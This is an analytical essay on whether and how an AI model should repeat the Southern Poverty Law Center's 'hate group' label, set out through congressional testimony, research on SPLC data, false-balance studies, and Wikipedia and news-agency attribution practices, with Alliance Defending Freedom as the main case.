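Civil rights groups defended the SPLC's record after its indictment in April 2026. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organizations, gave Congress the fullest defense in *Statement of Maya Wiley* (Wiley, 2026). Wiley said that SPLC informants helped convict a member of the neo-Nazi group Vanguard America who had sought a security clearance to work at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. Wiley also said that the SPLC warned the FBI of possible violence before the 2017 "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville, where a white supremacist killed Heather Heyer. Perliger notes that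 the Justice Department disputes the SPLC's account of what it shared in that period.

Bryan Fair, the SPLC's interim president, made a similar argument from its lawsuits in *Written Statement of Bryan K. Fair* (2026). The statement cites the suit that put the United Klans of America out of business and a $14 million judgment for Tanya Gersh, a Jewish woman in Montana, against a neo-Nazi who had incited people to harass her family. The United Klans verdict is about as strong a validation as a watchdog can get, because a jury heard evidence from both sides.

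Other leaders spoke more about the prosecution than about the SPLC's research. Marc Morial, president of the National Urban League, told the Associated Press (2026) that the indictment put the Justice Department in the position of defending the Klan. More than 100 groups, including the SPLC, signed a pact to support any organization the government unjustly targets, though the pact did not mention the indictment. Hurowitz (2026), in *We Knew They Were Paying Informants*, found 20 verified donors who all still supported the SPLC and thought it had spent their money well. They had answered a public call for responses, so they may not be typical.

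This support is good evidence that people who work against racism value the SPLC, but weaker evidence about contested labels. The SPLC belongs to Wiley's coalition, and Wiley cited massacres such as the one at the Tree of Life synagogue as examples of the violence that makes tracking necessary. Neither Wiley nor Fair defended a particular contested listing, and Wiley told the committee that people need not agree with all of the SPLC's strategies. David Neiwert, a former SPLC journalist, was also supportive but reserved. He told OPB that the current leadership was on a better track but still had a long way to go.

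### What leaving the label out can hide

The SPLC considers it more important to label groups with a foothold in the mainstream than to label the Klan. It reasons that everyone recognizes a Klansman, but a "wolf in sheep's clothing" is harder to spot. If a model drops the label whenever an organization looks respectable, it will withhold the warning from the readers who most need it.

Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors the press, has tried to show that newspapers leave out the "hate group" label. Cherry, in *Major Publications Fail To Identify Anti-LGBTQ Hate Groups In Transgender Policy Coverage*, reports counts from June 2014 to June 2016. The New York Times mentioned four prominent groups on the SPLC's list 60 times and never clearly identified any of them as a current hate group. It called them "conservative" in 18 mentions and gave no description in 14. One of the four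 was Westboro Baptist Church, notorious for picketing soldiers' funerals with anti-gay signs. The Washington Post used the label in six of its 74 mentions of such groups, and in February 2017 it described ADF as a "Christian legal organization".

The omission could affect how readers judge an argument. ADF presented *Masterpiece Cakeshop*, its Supreme Court case over a wedding cake, as being about free speech. Media Matters' *A compliant press helped bring Alliance Defending Freedom's anti-LGBTQ hate back* (2017) criticizes several major outlets for reporting ADF's role but not its long campaign against LGBTQ equality. Without that history, readers had less reason to question ADF's account of the case.

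Cherry's counts show that newspapers seldom used the label, but they don't measure how this affected readers' views of the organizations. Media Matters also found that newspapers often applied the label to white nationalist groups. It attributes the difference to timidity, but editors might have thought the label was better supported for those groups. Its article ends by suggesting that if journalists won't call ADF's work hate, they can give readers enough information to see it for themselves. That is sensible, but in suggesting it, Media Matters concedes that the facts can tell readers most of what the label would.

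### How researchers use the SPLC's data

Social scientists rely on the SPLC's lists and counts largely because few alternatives exist. Computer scientists use them too. *Latent Hatred* (2021) introduced a collection of tweets for studying hate speech that avoids open slurs. The researchers took the tweets from the accounts of hate groups and their followers, choosing groups from the eight largest ideological categories in an SPLC report. They then classified the tweets using their own scheme.

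The largest of the eight categories was "Black Separatist", with 27.1 percent of the groups. The SPLC eliminated that category in 2020, before the paper came out. Research data can contain judgments that a watchdog has since revised, and a model that learns from such data may repeat them.

Checking whether the SPLC's counts predict independently measured outcomes, such as hate crime, is a better test of their accuracy than how widely they are used. The results are mixed. *Hate Groups and Hate Crime* compared US states from 2002 to 2008 and found little evidence of a link. *White supremacist groups and hate crime* (Mulholland 2013) compared counties instead, on the reasoning that a chapter's influence is mostly local. It found that hate crimes were about 19 percent more likely in counties with an active white supremacist chapter, even after allowing for lasting differences between counties.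 *The Relationship Between Hate Groups and Far-Right Ideological Violence* also compared counties and linked the presence of an SPLC-listed group to serious far-right violence recorded in a separate database.

The two county studies suggest that the SPLC's data on where groups operate contain real information, but they don't prove that the groups cause the crimes. The SPLC finds groups partly through police and news reports, so a county whose police watch more closely for hate could have more recorded crimes and more recorded chapters.

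Mulholland's choice of groups is the more important limit for contested labels. The study covered the Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazis, racist skinheads and Christian Identity, a white supremacist religious movement. It left out the SPLC's miscellaneous category because that included groups that do not advocate violence. The best result for the SPLC's data therefore comes from groups whose labels hardly anyone disputes, and it is no evidence of whether "hate group" is the right description of a Christian legal organization.

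The SPLC's national count of white supremacist chapters rose from 350 to 488 between 1997 and 2007, while the hate crimes recorded by the FBI fell from 8,443 to 7,945. The SPLC didn't report how many members each chapter had, so a chapter that split in two would have looked like growth.

*Mismeasuring Militias* (Freilich and Pridemore, 2006) makes the most serious criticism. Earlier researchers had used counts from the SPLC and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) to try to explain why some states had more militias than others. Freilich and Pridemore reran the analyses with four different versions of the counts, and the choice of version often affected whether the results supported a theory. The criticism concerns militia totals from an earlier period, and a watchdog can miscount militias while describing each one correctly. Even so, it is a good reason for a model to name the source of any total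 it repeats.

Later researchers have used the data with similar caution. *Investigating the role of group-based morality in extreme behavioral expressions of prejudice* used SPLC counts to study whether people's moral values help explain where hate groups are active. Its authors warn that SPLC staff and volunteers compile the data, which may reflect their personal biases or the organization's. A model has little reason to be more confident in the data than specialists who use it with that warning.

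### False balance

The strongest objection to hedging is that it can mislead through false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favors one. Psychologists have studied false balance using climate change, on which scientists overwhelmingly agree. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), Megan Imundo and David Rapp found that coverage giving both sides can make people doubt that a scientific consensus exists.

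Reading conflicting expert comments can distort people's sense of how much experts agree, even when they also see the true numbers. In the experiments in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), every participant saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read conflicting comments from two of the experts. Those who read the comments were worse at telling issues on which experts largely agreed from issues on which they were divided.

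Attributing a label to advocacy groups could mislead readers even when the attribution is accurate. Suppose a model writes, "Some advocacy groups have called the Ku Klux Klan a hate group, a description that Klan leaders reject." Someone who knew nothing about the Klan would conclude that its character is a matter of opinion, because readers reasonably assume that a writer who hedges has some reason for doubt. The sentence leaves out the Klan's lynchings and bombings, and it doesn't mention that historians, courts and the federal government agree with the advocacy groups.

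However, attribution need not imply doubt. A model could write, "The SPLC lists this Klan chapter as a hate group, and the chapter's own newsletter calls for a whites-only country." This names the source and leaves the reader in no doubt about the chapter. The problem with the hedged version is that it vaguely cites "some advocacy groups" and leaves the denial unanswered. Imundo and Rapp's work supports this reply. Reminding participants of the expert consensus reduced the weight they gave to climate change deniers, even when they read both sides (Northwestern University, 2022).

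The comparison with climate change works for the Klan but not for Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF). Researchers have measured agreement among climate scientists, but there seems to be no similar count of what scholars of extremism think about ADF, and a listing by one watchdog, the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), isn't a consensus. Calling a hedge about ADF "false balance" assumes that the evidence favors the SPLC, which ADF and its defenders dispute.

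### Independent agreement and broad categories

A model should state a label as fact when independent sources agree on it, based on the group's own words and acts. The Klan clearly meets this standard, and even the prosecutors who charged the SPLC call such groups violent extremists. The standard is harder to meet when only one watchdog has applied the label.

The Center for Immigration Studies, which argues for less immigration, is on the SPLC's list too. Its head, Mark Krikorian, dismissed the SPLC's complaints as trivial, so PolitiFact reviewed the evidence. It found that the case against the center rested on some of its associations rather than its current work. The center sued in 2019 to get off the list and lost. But US courts generally protect such labels as opinion, so losing the suit doesn't show that the label fits.

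These labels are also so broad that they tell a reader very little about what an organization does. "Hate group" covers both organizations that have murdered people and ones that file lawsuits, and the category can become broader as others reuse it. *Psychological and Personality Profiles of Political Extremists* (2017) took its "right-wing extremist groups" from the SPLC's database, including Tea Party Nation, a conservative political network listed under "General Hate". The study's list of left-wing extremists was no narrower, and began with the Democratic Socialists of America.

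Levi, the SPLC's strategy chief, describes the designation as "our opinion and protected under the First Amendment", so a model that states it as fact in its own voice goes further than Levi does. Expert opinions can still deserve deference, and patients are usually wise to accept a radiologist's opinion of a scan. But a biopsy can prove the radiologist wrong, and no comparable test can settle whether ADF's record amounts to maligning a class of people.

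## The case for discounting the watchdog and leaving the label out

Critics of the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) argue that it stretched the term "hate group" to cover its political opponents, that it raises money by exaggerating hate, and that companies have used its list to punish lawful organizations. If they are right, a model should give the label little weight, or perhaps leave it out. The House Judiciary Committee heard testimony making their case from Tyler O'Neil of the Daily Signal on 20 May 2026 and from Ryan Bangert of Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF) on 9 June. Both talked about donors, companies and government rather than chatbots.

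### A wider category

Bangert (2026), in *Testimony Before the House Committee on Judiciary*, says the SPLC concentrated on the Klan and other openly racist groups until November 2010, when it began listing Christian organizations for their positions on marriage and sexuality. Among them was the Family Research Council, which lobbies in Washington. More recent additions include Focus on the Family, a ministry that gives advice on marriage and parenting, and several parents' groups that campaign over school lessons. Bangert argues that many organizations are on the SPLC's map only because they disagree with its politics.

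The category has widened, but Bangert's explanation leaves out the SPLC's evidence. The Family Research Council likened being gay to pedophilia as recently as 2010, according to Mother Jones' *In Attacking Amazon, Matt Gaetz Boosts a Terrorist Organization* (2020). That comparison goes well beyond a position on marriage, though a reader may still think it isn't enough to justify the label. Bangert also includes the parents' groups among those "branded hateful", but the SPLC lists them as antigovernment groups, not hate groups.

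O'Neil has a better complaint about the antigovernment category. In 2017 Richard Cohen, then the SPLC's president, said that antifa wasn't a hate group because it didn't target people for their race, religion or sexual orientation. In *Just How Deceptive Is the SPLC's 'Hate Map'?*, O'Neil (2023) replies that this doesn't explain why antifa is also missing from the antigovernment list. The SPLC's definition does explain it, because an antigovernment group must spread conspiracy theories about leftist elites. A far-left group is unlikely to do that, so the SPLC is following its own criteria, but those criteria almost automatically exclude the far left. A model shouldn't treat an organization's absence from the map as evidence that it is moderate.

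### Fundraising and the 267 percent figure

The SPLC has an incentive to make hate look widespread, because alarmed donors give more. O'Neil points out in his written testimony, *'Making Hate Pay'* (2026), that contributions rose from more than $50 million in the year to October 2016 to $132 million in the next, when white supremacists rallied in Charlottesville. By October 2024 the SPLC had more than $822 million in assets. Bob Moser, the former SPLC writer, recalled that many employees felt like pawns in "a highly profitable scam".

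Both witnesses also quote Nathan Robinson, the editor of the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, who in 2019 called the Hate Map an "outright fraud" designed to scare older liberals into writing checks. Robinson's complaint is that the map exaggerates the danger, and someone could agree with him and still think ADF's record on gay rights is terrible.

The donations don't prove that large counts bring in money. The jump came in a year with a presidential election and the Charlottesville rally, and either could have prompted people to give. The SPLC also reported fewer hate groups two years in a row, as Hot Air's *The SPLC "hate map" is worse than you know* (2023) acknowledges. The count fell from 940 to 838 in 2020 and to 733 in 2021, which is some evidence that the SPLC's aim isn't to frighten people.

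The SPLC's next announcement, *Hate Groups Are Descending on Main Street America*, was more misleading. It gave a total of 1,225 active groups for 2022, which isn't comparable with the earlier 733 because it includes antigovernment groups.

O'Neil's claim that the SPLC inflates hate by "at least 267%" comes from the same 2022 map. He subtracted 710 chapters of larger organizations, which left 515 entries. He then got to 459 by removing 46 organizations that he considers the SPLC's ideological opponents, including ADF, and 10 that he says barely exist or aren't groups, such as a fashion boutique.

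The 267 percent figure is calculated correctly but described incorrectly. The SPLC's total is 267 percent of O'Neil's, which makes it 167 percent larger. *The Southern Poverty Law Center's dishonest 'hate' data*, in the Washington Examiner, repeated the mistake as inflation of "at least 266%".

Chapters also make up 93 percent of the entries O'Neil removed. They include 77 chapters of the Proud Boys and 48 of the white nationalist group Patriot Front, so most of the supposed inflation has nothing to do with whether conservative Christians belong on the map. Only the 46 "opponents" are relevant to that question, and O'Neil removed them on his own judgment. He told the committee that he hadn't analyzed each of the remaining 459 and that even this number was probably too high. He also treats the whole total as a count of "hate", while the SPLC reports hate groups and antigovernment groups separately,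 with 595 and 835 respectively in 2023.

Other critics' numbers also need checking. Tina Descovich, a co-founder of Moms for Liberty, told Fox News that the group's affiliates make up more than half of the map (Creitz, 2026, *SPLC faces blowback from 'hate map' targets after DOJ fraud indictment*). By O'Neil's count, their share is about 18 percent.

The individual errors O'Neil reports are more useful than his total. The 2022 map showed 13 chapters of ACT for America, a group that campaigns against radical Islam, although its executive director had said it stopped having chapters in 2020. Two Catholic organizations on the map had apparently closed. A model that repeats a listing without checking whether the organization still exists could describe a defunct group as active.

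### Campaigns against the groups it lists

The SPLC also tries to put the organizations it rates out of business. Bangert quotes Mark Potok, a former SPLC senior fellow, saying on video, "our aim in life is to destroy these groups". In October 2018 the SPLC and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, led more than 40 organizations in launching Change the Terms, a set of model policies for internet companies. Under the policies, payment processors would not let groups use their services to fund "hateful activities". The coalition promised to grade companies in public report cards.

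Patrick McKenzie, who writes about the financial industry, gives a similar account from the companies' side in *Notes on a non-profit indicted for bank fraud*. McKenzie worked at Stripe, a payments company that the coalition lobbied, and still advises it. McKenzie estimates that the coalition held hundreds of meetings with companies. Employees who attended, none of whom were willing to be named, described threats of bad publicity and accusations of taking "blood money". McKenzie also quotes testimony to Congress in which the SPLC called targeting these organizations' funding "a key part" of its strategy.

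But the SPLC also presents its list as a reference work. Brooks (2020), in *SPLC Testifies Before Congress on Financing of Domestic Terrorism*, told lawmakers that journalists, police and scholars use the list extensively. Those readers should know that the people who compile it want the listed groups to fail.

The SPLC's evidence can be true even though it campaigns against the groups it profiles. Anti-smoking groups want tobacco companies to fail, and they are right that smoking causes cancer. But a campaigner has little reason to publish evidence that helps the group it opposes, such as a retraction or a change of leadership, so a model that relies on an SPLC profile should look for that evidence elsewhere.

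### How companies used the list as a filter

Bangert's testimony is mainly about what happened after companies began to screen organizations against the SPLC's list. The best-documented case is AmazonSmile, a now-discontinued program that gave 0.5 percent of eligible purchases to a charity the customer chose. Amazon removed ADF from the program in May 2018. The Washington Times (2018) reported that Amazon relied on two sources to decide which charities broke its rules, the SPLC and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that keeps the US sanctions list. PinkNews' *Amazon blocks anti-LGBT hate group from charity 'Smile' program* (2018), which is hostile to ADF, also attributes the removal to the SPLC's listing.

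Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, confirmed the arrangement to Congress in July 2020. He called it "an imperfect system" and asked for suggestions of better sources, according to the House transcript. Representative Matt Gaetz, who had raised the matter, suggested only "a divorce from the SPLC".

The evidence about Benevity, whose software manages charitable giving for employees of nearly 1,000 companies, is less clear. Bangert quotes a company document that describes "an in-house list that builds on" the SPLC's. The quotation is real, but it appears in a report by the Daily Caller News Foundation, not in the Intercept article that Bangert credits. Benevity told the Daily Signal in April 2026 that its clients may choose to use the SPLC's list but that this is "not a default setting".

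*250 Major Companies Still Use SPLC to Screen Donations* (O'Neil, 2026) reports that 252 companies use Benevity's SPLC filter. The count comes from 1792 Exchange, a group that wants Benevity to drop the filter. It may be out of date. O'Neil lists Salesforce among the companies, but *Are Corporations Finally Conceding the SPLC Pushes Bias?*, from Focus on the Family's Daily Citizen, reports that Salesforce has stopped using the filter.

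Pantheon, which hosts websites, relied on its own judgment more than Bangert suggests. It at first ignored calls on social media to drop ADF as a customer, then in October 2023 announced a policy that Bangert quotes as a promise to "avoid taking on" hate groups designated by the SPLC. Pantheon's *Open Letter on Elevating Our Standards* says, as an example, that its new standards will "help us avoid" such groups. The standard covers organizations whose primary purpose is organized hate, election misinformation or climate change denial. Pantheon called the policy "deliberately narrow" and said it wouldn't turn away an advocacy group with a broad platform over one objectionable position. Bangert says that Pantheon then declined to renew ADF's contract. If so, the SPLC's list may have influenced the decision, but the policy didn't require Pantheon to follow it.

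McKenzie distinguishes between using the list for advice, where an employee looks into each match and decides what to do, and giving it "delegated authority," where a match automatically blocks the account or donation, as a match with the OFAC list would. AmazonSmile delegated its decision, while Pantheon's letter describes something closer to advice.

McKenzie's other public examples are also from workplace giving. Millie, a smaller platform, wrote on its blog that it did all its vetting through the SPLC. Groundswell used to refuse donations to any group the SPLC called a hate group, but now says clients can set their own restrictions. McKenzie believes that financial companies also delegate decisions to the SPLC for more important products, but names none. Bangert quotes McKenzie on this point, so Bangert's testimony is not a second source.

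### How a judgment becomes a yes-or-no field

These filters do harm partly because they discard the reasoning behind the label. The SPLC lists an organization and may publish a profile with quotations and dates. A screening vendor copies the organization's name, matches it to a tax number and records only that it is listed. Once an employer turns on the filter, an employee who wants to give the organization $20 can't find it in a search.

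By that point the employee can't see the quotations, their dates, the SPLC's criteria or even its name. The employee sees the same "yes" for ADF as for a Klan chapter. Amazon at least named its source, but according to Bangert it told ADF only that the SPLC listed the group "in an ineligible category".

When a company relies on a watchdog's list, both the reasons for excluding a particular charity and the responsibility for doing so can be lost. Christian Today's *Amazon bars Christian group from receiving Amazon Smiles donations* reports that an Amazon spokesperson said the company used the SPLC's list to "remove ourselves" from the decision. The SPLC can say that it only published an opinion, so neither organization has to defend the exclusion.

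Labels can also get distorted in search results. Kenaz Filan, a writer who urges caution about both the SPLC and its prosecution, looked up the John Birch Society, a conservative group founded in 1958. In *The Impersistence of Memory*, published in Notes from the End of Time, Filan reports learning from Google only that the SPLC lists the society as a hate group. The SPLC actually lists it as an antigovernment group. Filan also complains that the SPLC's map gives each group's location and category but not the reason for listing it.

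The closest precedent for a chatbot is GuideStar, a website where donors look up charities. In 2017 it added the SPLC's labels to charities' profiles, then removed them within weeks after a backlash, according to Christianity Today's *Christian Orgs Labeled Hate Groups on Top Charity Site* (2017). Although GuideStar was informing donors and not blocking their gifts, a label on a charity's profile gets much of its authority from the website that displays it, just as a label in a chatbot's answer gets much of its authority from the chatbot.

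A model that calls ADF a hate group without saying who applied the label or why does the same thing as the database filter, though a model can easily include both. This part of the critics' case is a good argument against repeating the label alone, but it supports adding context at least as well as it supports leaving the label out.

### The attack on the Family Research Council

Critics also argue that the label can get people killed. On 15 August 2012, Floyd Lee Corkins II entered the Family Research Council's headquarters in Washington and shot Leo Johnson, the building manager, in the arm. Johnson wrestled the gun away. Corkins pleaded guilty to three felonies, including a terrorism offense, and received a 25-year sentence, according to the Justice Department's *Virginia Man Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*.

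Bangert told the committee that Corkins had used the SPLC's website to choose his target. Metro Weekly, an LGBTQ magazine in Washington, also reports that Corkins told investigators the names came from the SPLC's online list of anti-gay groups. The day after the shooting, the council's president, Tony Perkins, said that organizations like the SPLC had given Corkins "a license to shoot an unarmed man", according to Christianity Today. The SPLC denied the connection.

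The evidence supports Bangert's view more than Perkins's. The list helped Corkins choose a target, but according to the Justice Department, Corkins had thought about such violence for years. Corkins was also angry at the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A for opposing gay marriage, and brought 15 of its sandwiches to smear on the victims' faces. It is impossible to know whether Corkins would have attacked someone without the list.

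O'Neil and Bangert also bring up the murder of Charlie Kirk, which came months after the SPLC added Kirk's organization, Turning Point USA, to its map. They offer only the timing as evidence of a link.

Any criticism that names an organization could lead an attacker to it. That includes criticism of the SPLC, whose offices arsonists firebombed in 1983. The risk is greatest when a user seems to want a list of targets or their addresses. A model can refuse that request and still tell another user what the SPLC says about the Family Research Council.

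### Whether a model should leave the label out

The SPLC's labels could be right even if its critics are right about its bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a watchdog lists 90 percent of the organizations that fit its definition and 30 percent of those that don't. A listing then triples the odds that an organization fits. If political bias led the watchdog to list 90 percent of both kinds, a listing would leave the odds unchanged. Someone who distrusts the SPLC completely should therefore ignore its label for ADF and read ADF's briefs and books, which may or may not support the label.

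Gaetz's exchange with Bezos shows the danger of rejecting the whole list. Gaetz named several organizations he thought the SPLC had treated unfairly, including the Jewish Defense League. Mother Jones points out that the FBI called it a "right-wing terrorist group" in 2001, and federal officials held it responsible for 15 acts of terrorism between 1980 and 1985.

Leaving the label out would also make some ordinary questions impossible to answer. A user who asks why Amazon dropped ADF needs to know about the SPLC's list, and so does one who asks what Bangert told Congress. Omitting the label makes more sense when it is irrelevant to the question. A student who wants a summary of the ruling in *303 Creative* doesn't need the SPLC's opinion of the lawyers who won it.

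A developer could still decide that the SPLC is too partisan to cite. That rule would be slanted unless the developer applied the same test to everyone, and many of the SPLC's critics would fail it. 1792 Exchange, which counts the filter's users, also campaigns against the filter. Awake Illinois, a parents' group, used the SPLC's indictment to solicit donations, and the head of PragerU, a conservative video producer on the SPLC's map, called the SPLC "an actual hate group", according to Creitz. O'Neil's testimony takes its figures for attacks on Catholic churches from CatholicVote, an advocacy group. A model that dropped the SPLC's labels but repeated these claims would be slanted toward the SPLC's critics.

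In *Big Finance Might Be Dooming the SPLC*, Rainey Reitman (2026), a co-founder of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, applies the same standard to both sides. Reitman objects to large donor funds cutting off the SPLC before any trial, and to the SPLC trying to get such funds to cut off conservative groups. This is a defense of access to money, and it gives a model no reason to hide what the SPLC has said about ADF or what ADF has said about the SPLC.

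## The case for attributing the label to its source

Attributing a label means saying, in the same sentence, who applies it. For example, a model can write that the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) lists Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF) as a hate group, and then describe what ADF does, rather than stating the label as fact or leaving it out. Wikipedia and several large news organizations have similar rules, though they differ on when a writer may state a description as fact.

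Attribution lets readers decide how far to trust the label. The SPLC's standing has changed considerably since 2025 and is still changing. Crozier (2026), in *SPLC was suspected of more crimes than current charges show*, reported in November that the Justice Department had reviewed allegations against the SPLC that went far beyond the current charges. Readers can take such news into account, or decide that it has no bearing on what ADF wrote in its briefs, only if they know that ADF's "hate group" label comes from the SPLC.

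Naming the source also makes mistakes easier to catch. If a model writes that the SPLC lists Moms for Liberty as a hate group, a reader can check the SPLC's map and see that the model is wrong. If the model doesn't mention the SPLC, the reader may not know whose list to check.

### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have argued about labels for longer and in more detail than almost anyone, and chatbots draw heavily on the resulting articles. The most important rule the volunteers have written is the neutral point of view policy, which *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) describes as one of the encyclopedia's five foundational pillars. The rules below are those of the English edition, one of more than two hundred language editions with their own policies.

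Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should not state seriously contested claims as facts, or facts as opinions. When reliable sources agree on something, editors should normally state it in Wikipedia's own voice, without wording that makes it look disputed. Attribution is meant for disputed claims, so an editor who attributes everything also breaks the policy.

Wikipedia's Manual of Style has a separate guideline on loaded words, *MOS:LABEL*. Under its June 2025 wording, value-laden labels are "best avoided unless widely used by reliable sources", and even then editors should attribute them in the text. Its examples include "extremist", "terrorist", "cult" and "neo-Nazi". "Hate group" is not among them, but the guideline isn't limited to its examples.

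According to Wikipedia's essay on how to cover hate groups, editors should not read that guideline as requiring them to attribute "neo-Nazi" even when every source agrees on it. In the essay's example, the local paper calls a group Nazis, The New York Times calls them fascists, and the group has praised Hitler at a protest. The essay argues that the article should then be as clear as its sources, because the neutrality policy outranks the style guideline.

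The essay's next example is closer to ADF's case. In it, most sources, mainly mainstream and left-leaning outlets, call a group homophobic, while a smaller number of right-leaning ones say it stands for family values. The essay recommends that editors report both views and adopt neither. This is the opinion of some editors, not policy, but it resolves the conflict sensibly. The strength of a label's wording should depend on how far the sources agree, not on how offensive the label is.

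The essay lets editors leave out a group's bare denial, since a group has no special claim to be believed about itself. A denial qualifies for inclusion if news outlets cover it widely, report evidence for it, or write about events that follow from it, such as a libel suit. A Klan leader's statement that the Klan hates nobody usually wouldn't qualify, but ADF's reply easily does, because its executives have presented it to the White House and to Congress.

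Protect Democracy's *Reporting on Extremism* (2026), a guide for newsrooms, gives another reason to be careful with replies from violent groups. It recommends giving clear information about the threat such groups pose without letting them "shape or amplify their narrative" through the press. A model that automatically gave every labeled organization a sentence of rebuttal would go against this advice.

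### How Wikipedia's editors rate the watchdogs

Wikipedia's editors decide in public discussions which sources are reliable and record the results in the perennial sources list. The list has rated the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) "generally reliable", but in 2025 its entry also described the SPLC as biased and opinionated. Under the 2025 entry, editors were supposed to attribute the SPLC's views, especially when it labels hate groups, and to avoid automatically putting its classifications in an article's opening section. A model could reasonably follow the editors' approach, relying on the SPLC for facts while treating its labels as opinions.

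Wikipedia's rating of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is more divided. In June 2024, after a two-month discussion involving 120 editors, Wikipedia downgraded the ADL to "generally unreliable" on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, including when it labels pro-Palestinian activists as antisemitic. The editors still rated it generally reliable on American hate groups and extremism. They accepted its database of hate symbols as evidence that a symbol exists, but not for the symbol's history. More than 40 Jewish organizations criticized the downgrade. Whether or not the downgrade was justified, rating a watchdog by topic is more useful than giving it a single score, since the ADL may know a great deal about neo-Nazi symbols and still be a party to the argument over Israel.

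Critics on several sides dispute Wikipedia's neutrality. The ADL, which has its own quarrel with Wikipedia, argues in *Damage Done* (2026) that bias still shapes the encyclopedia and that the work of banned editors remains unreviewed. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now one of its harshest critics, thinks the neutrality policy has become a fiction. In *Even Claude finds bias throughout Wikipedia* (2026), he proposes renaming it "the establishment point of view". His evidence is a review Claude wrote for him, covering articles on ten topics. A model's review of ten topics provides examples but doesn't measure how biased the encyclopedia is as a whole.

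Sanger is right that rules about weight are only as neutral as the choice of sources they are applied to. Wikipedia's perennial sources list rates The New York Times and The Nation as generally reliable, National Review as marginal, and The Daily Caller as a source to avoid almost entirely. It rates some left-wing outlets as harshly as The Daily Caller, including Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone. But an editor who follows every rule on attribution will probably find more sources rated reliable that repeat the SPLC's label than dispute it. That could be because the excluded outlets are less accurate or because the editors lean left, and editors can't determine which by following rules about attribution. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson has argued that rating sources led Wikipedia to take sides on contested subjects and made it appear liberal, but also made it much better at resisting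 pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

### News agencies and broadcasters

The Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, emphasizes description more than attribution. For example, it told journalists not to use "alt-right", a name that some white nationalists had chosen for themselves, without defining it, because the term might exist mainly as a "public-relations device" (Poynter, 2016). AP also told journalists not to let such groups define themselves, and to report their actions, associations, history and positions, "as well as how others see them" (Romper, *Associated Press "Alt-Right" Guidelines Are Strict About One Very Specific Point*).

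The Associated Press (AP) doesn't require its writers to attribute every harsh word. Its guidance after the 2017 Charlottesville rally let writers decide which description "most aptly applies" to a group. AP became more cautious about individuals. Missouri State University's *associated press updates* (2019) summarizes an AP rule against using "racist", or any other label, as a noun for a person. Under the rule, journalists should describe the person's words or actions instead.

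An AP reporter can call an organization white supremacist without quoting a watchdog. That label is easier to defend than "hate group" because it describes a belief that the reporter can usually confirm in the organization's own publications. It is also more specific, since "hate group" leaves out whom the group is supposed to hate.

AP's warning against letting groups define themselves now applies to chatbots. Alliance Defending Freedom publishes a file for language models, last updated on 17 September 2026, that describes ADF as the world's largest legal organization defending causes such as religious liberty, free expression and parents' rights. This is legitimate, and a model can learn from the file how ADF sees itself. But a model that attributes the SPLC's label and then repeats ADF's description in its own voice is applying the attribution rule to only one side.

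News organizations don't always follow their own advice. The partisan 2021 Daily Kos article *Associated Press soft pedals far right nativist groups to its readers* accuses AP of repeating information from anti-immigration groups without mentioning that the SPLC lists them as hate groups. If the accusation is accurate, AP could have fixed the omission with a short clause attributing the label to the SPLC. The article's full headline refers to the groups' "hate group status", as if the SPLC's list were an official register.

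Reuters and the BBC have a stricter rule for "terrorist". Reuters has long told its journalists to apply the word to particular people, groups or attacks only when quoting or attributing it. The BBC's guidelines warn that the word can be a barrier to understanding and suggest more specific ones, such as "bomber" or "gunman". After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, British politicians pressed the BBC to call Hamas terrorists. The BBC continued to attribute the word, often by saying that the British government bans Hamas as a terrorist organization.

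The BBC attributed the word "terrorist" to its source even though a government had legally designated Hamas a terrorist group. A watchdog's label has no legal authority, so the case for naming its source is stronger. But many viewers took the BBC's caution as reluctance to condemn a massacre, and a model that attributes a label will sometimes give the same impression. The BBC's best answer was that it had described the killings in detail.

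Careful wording hasn't kept the AP out of politics either. In February 2025 President Trump expelled its reporters from the Oval Office after it kept using the name "Gulf of Mexico". According to Axios' *MAGA's list of AP grievances* (2025), Republicans had resented the stylebook's guidance on race, gender and immigration for more than a decade. The AP still chooses contested words itself. Its stylebook editor, Bratton (2026), announced in April 2026 that it would call Israel's military actions in southern Lebanon an invasion. With "invasion", a reporter can at least establish whether troops have crossed a border.

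### How two encyclopedias describe ADF

Wikipedia's article on ADF, as it stood in the autumn of 2026, opens by calling it an American "conservative Christian legal advocacy group". It then covers ADF's work, offices and influence, and lists well-known people connected with it, including Mike Johnson and Justice Amy Coney Barrett. The SPLC's label comes at the end of that passage, in a sentence that names the SPLC but gives neither a reason for the listing nor a reply from ADF. Someone who reads only the introduction therefore learns who applies the label but nothing about the dispute over it.

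The article gives the SPLC's reasons and ADF's reply much further down. There it dates the listing to 2016 and quotes a description of it as "a judgment call" that went up to the SPLC's top leadership. It attributes the listing to ADF's brief in *Lawrence v. Texas*. This understates the SPLC's case, which also relies on ADF's statements about pedophilia and its support for sterilization laws. The article also quotes Michael Farris, who ran ADF until 2022, calling the label a "troubling smear" and "slander".

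The article attributes the evidence less carefully than the label. It states in Wikipedia's own voice that ADF "unsuccessfully called for the recriminalization of homosexual acts" in 2003 and linked homosexuality to pedophilia. The only source given is the SPLC's profile, cited in a footnote that most readers won't open. The sentence also overstates what happened, because Texas still had its law against gay sex, which ADF's brief defended. A model that learned from this article could attribute the label correctly and still repeat the SPLC's account of the evidence as fact.

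According to another sentence, the gay rights organizations GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign have claimed that ADF works with "other extremist groups". The word "other" implies that ADF is also an extremist group, but readers can't tell whether that judgment came from the two organizations or from the editor who summarized them.

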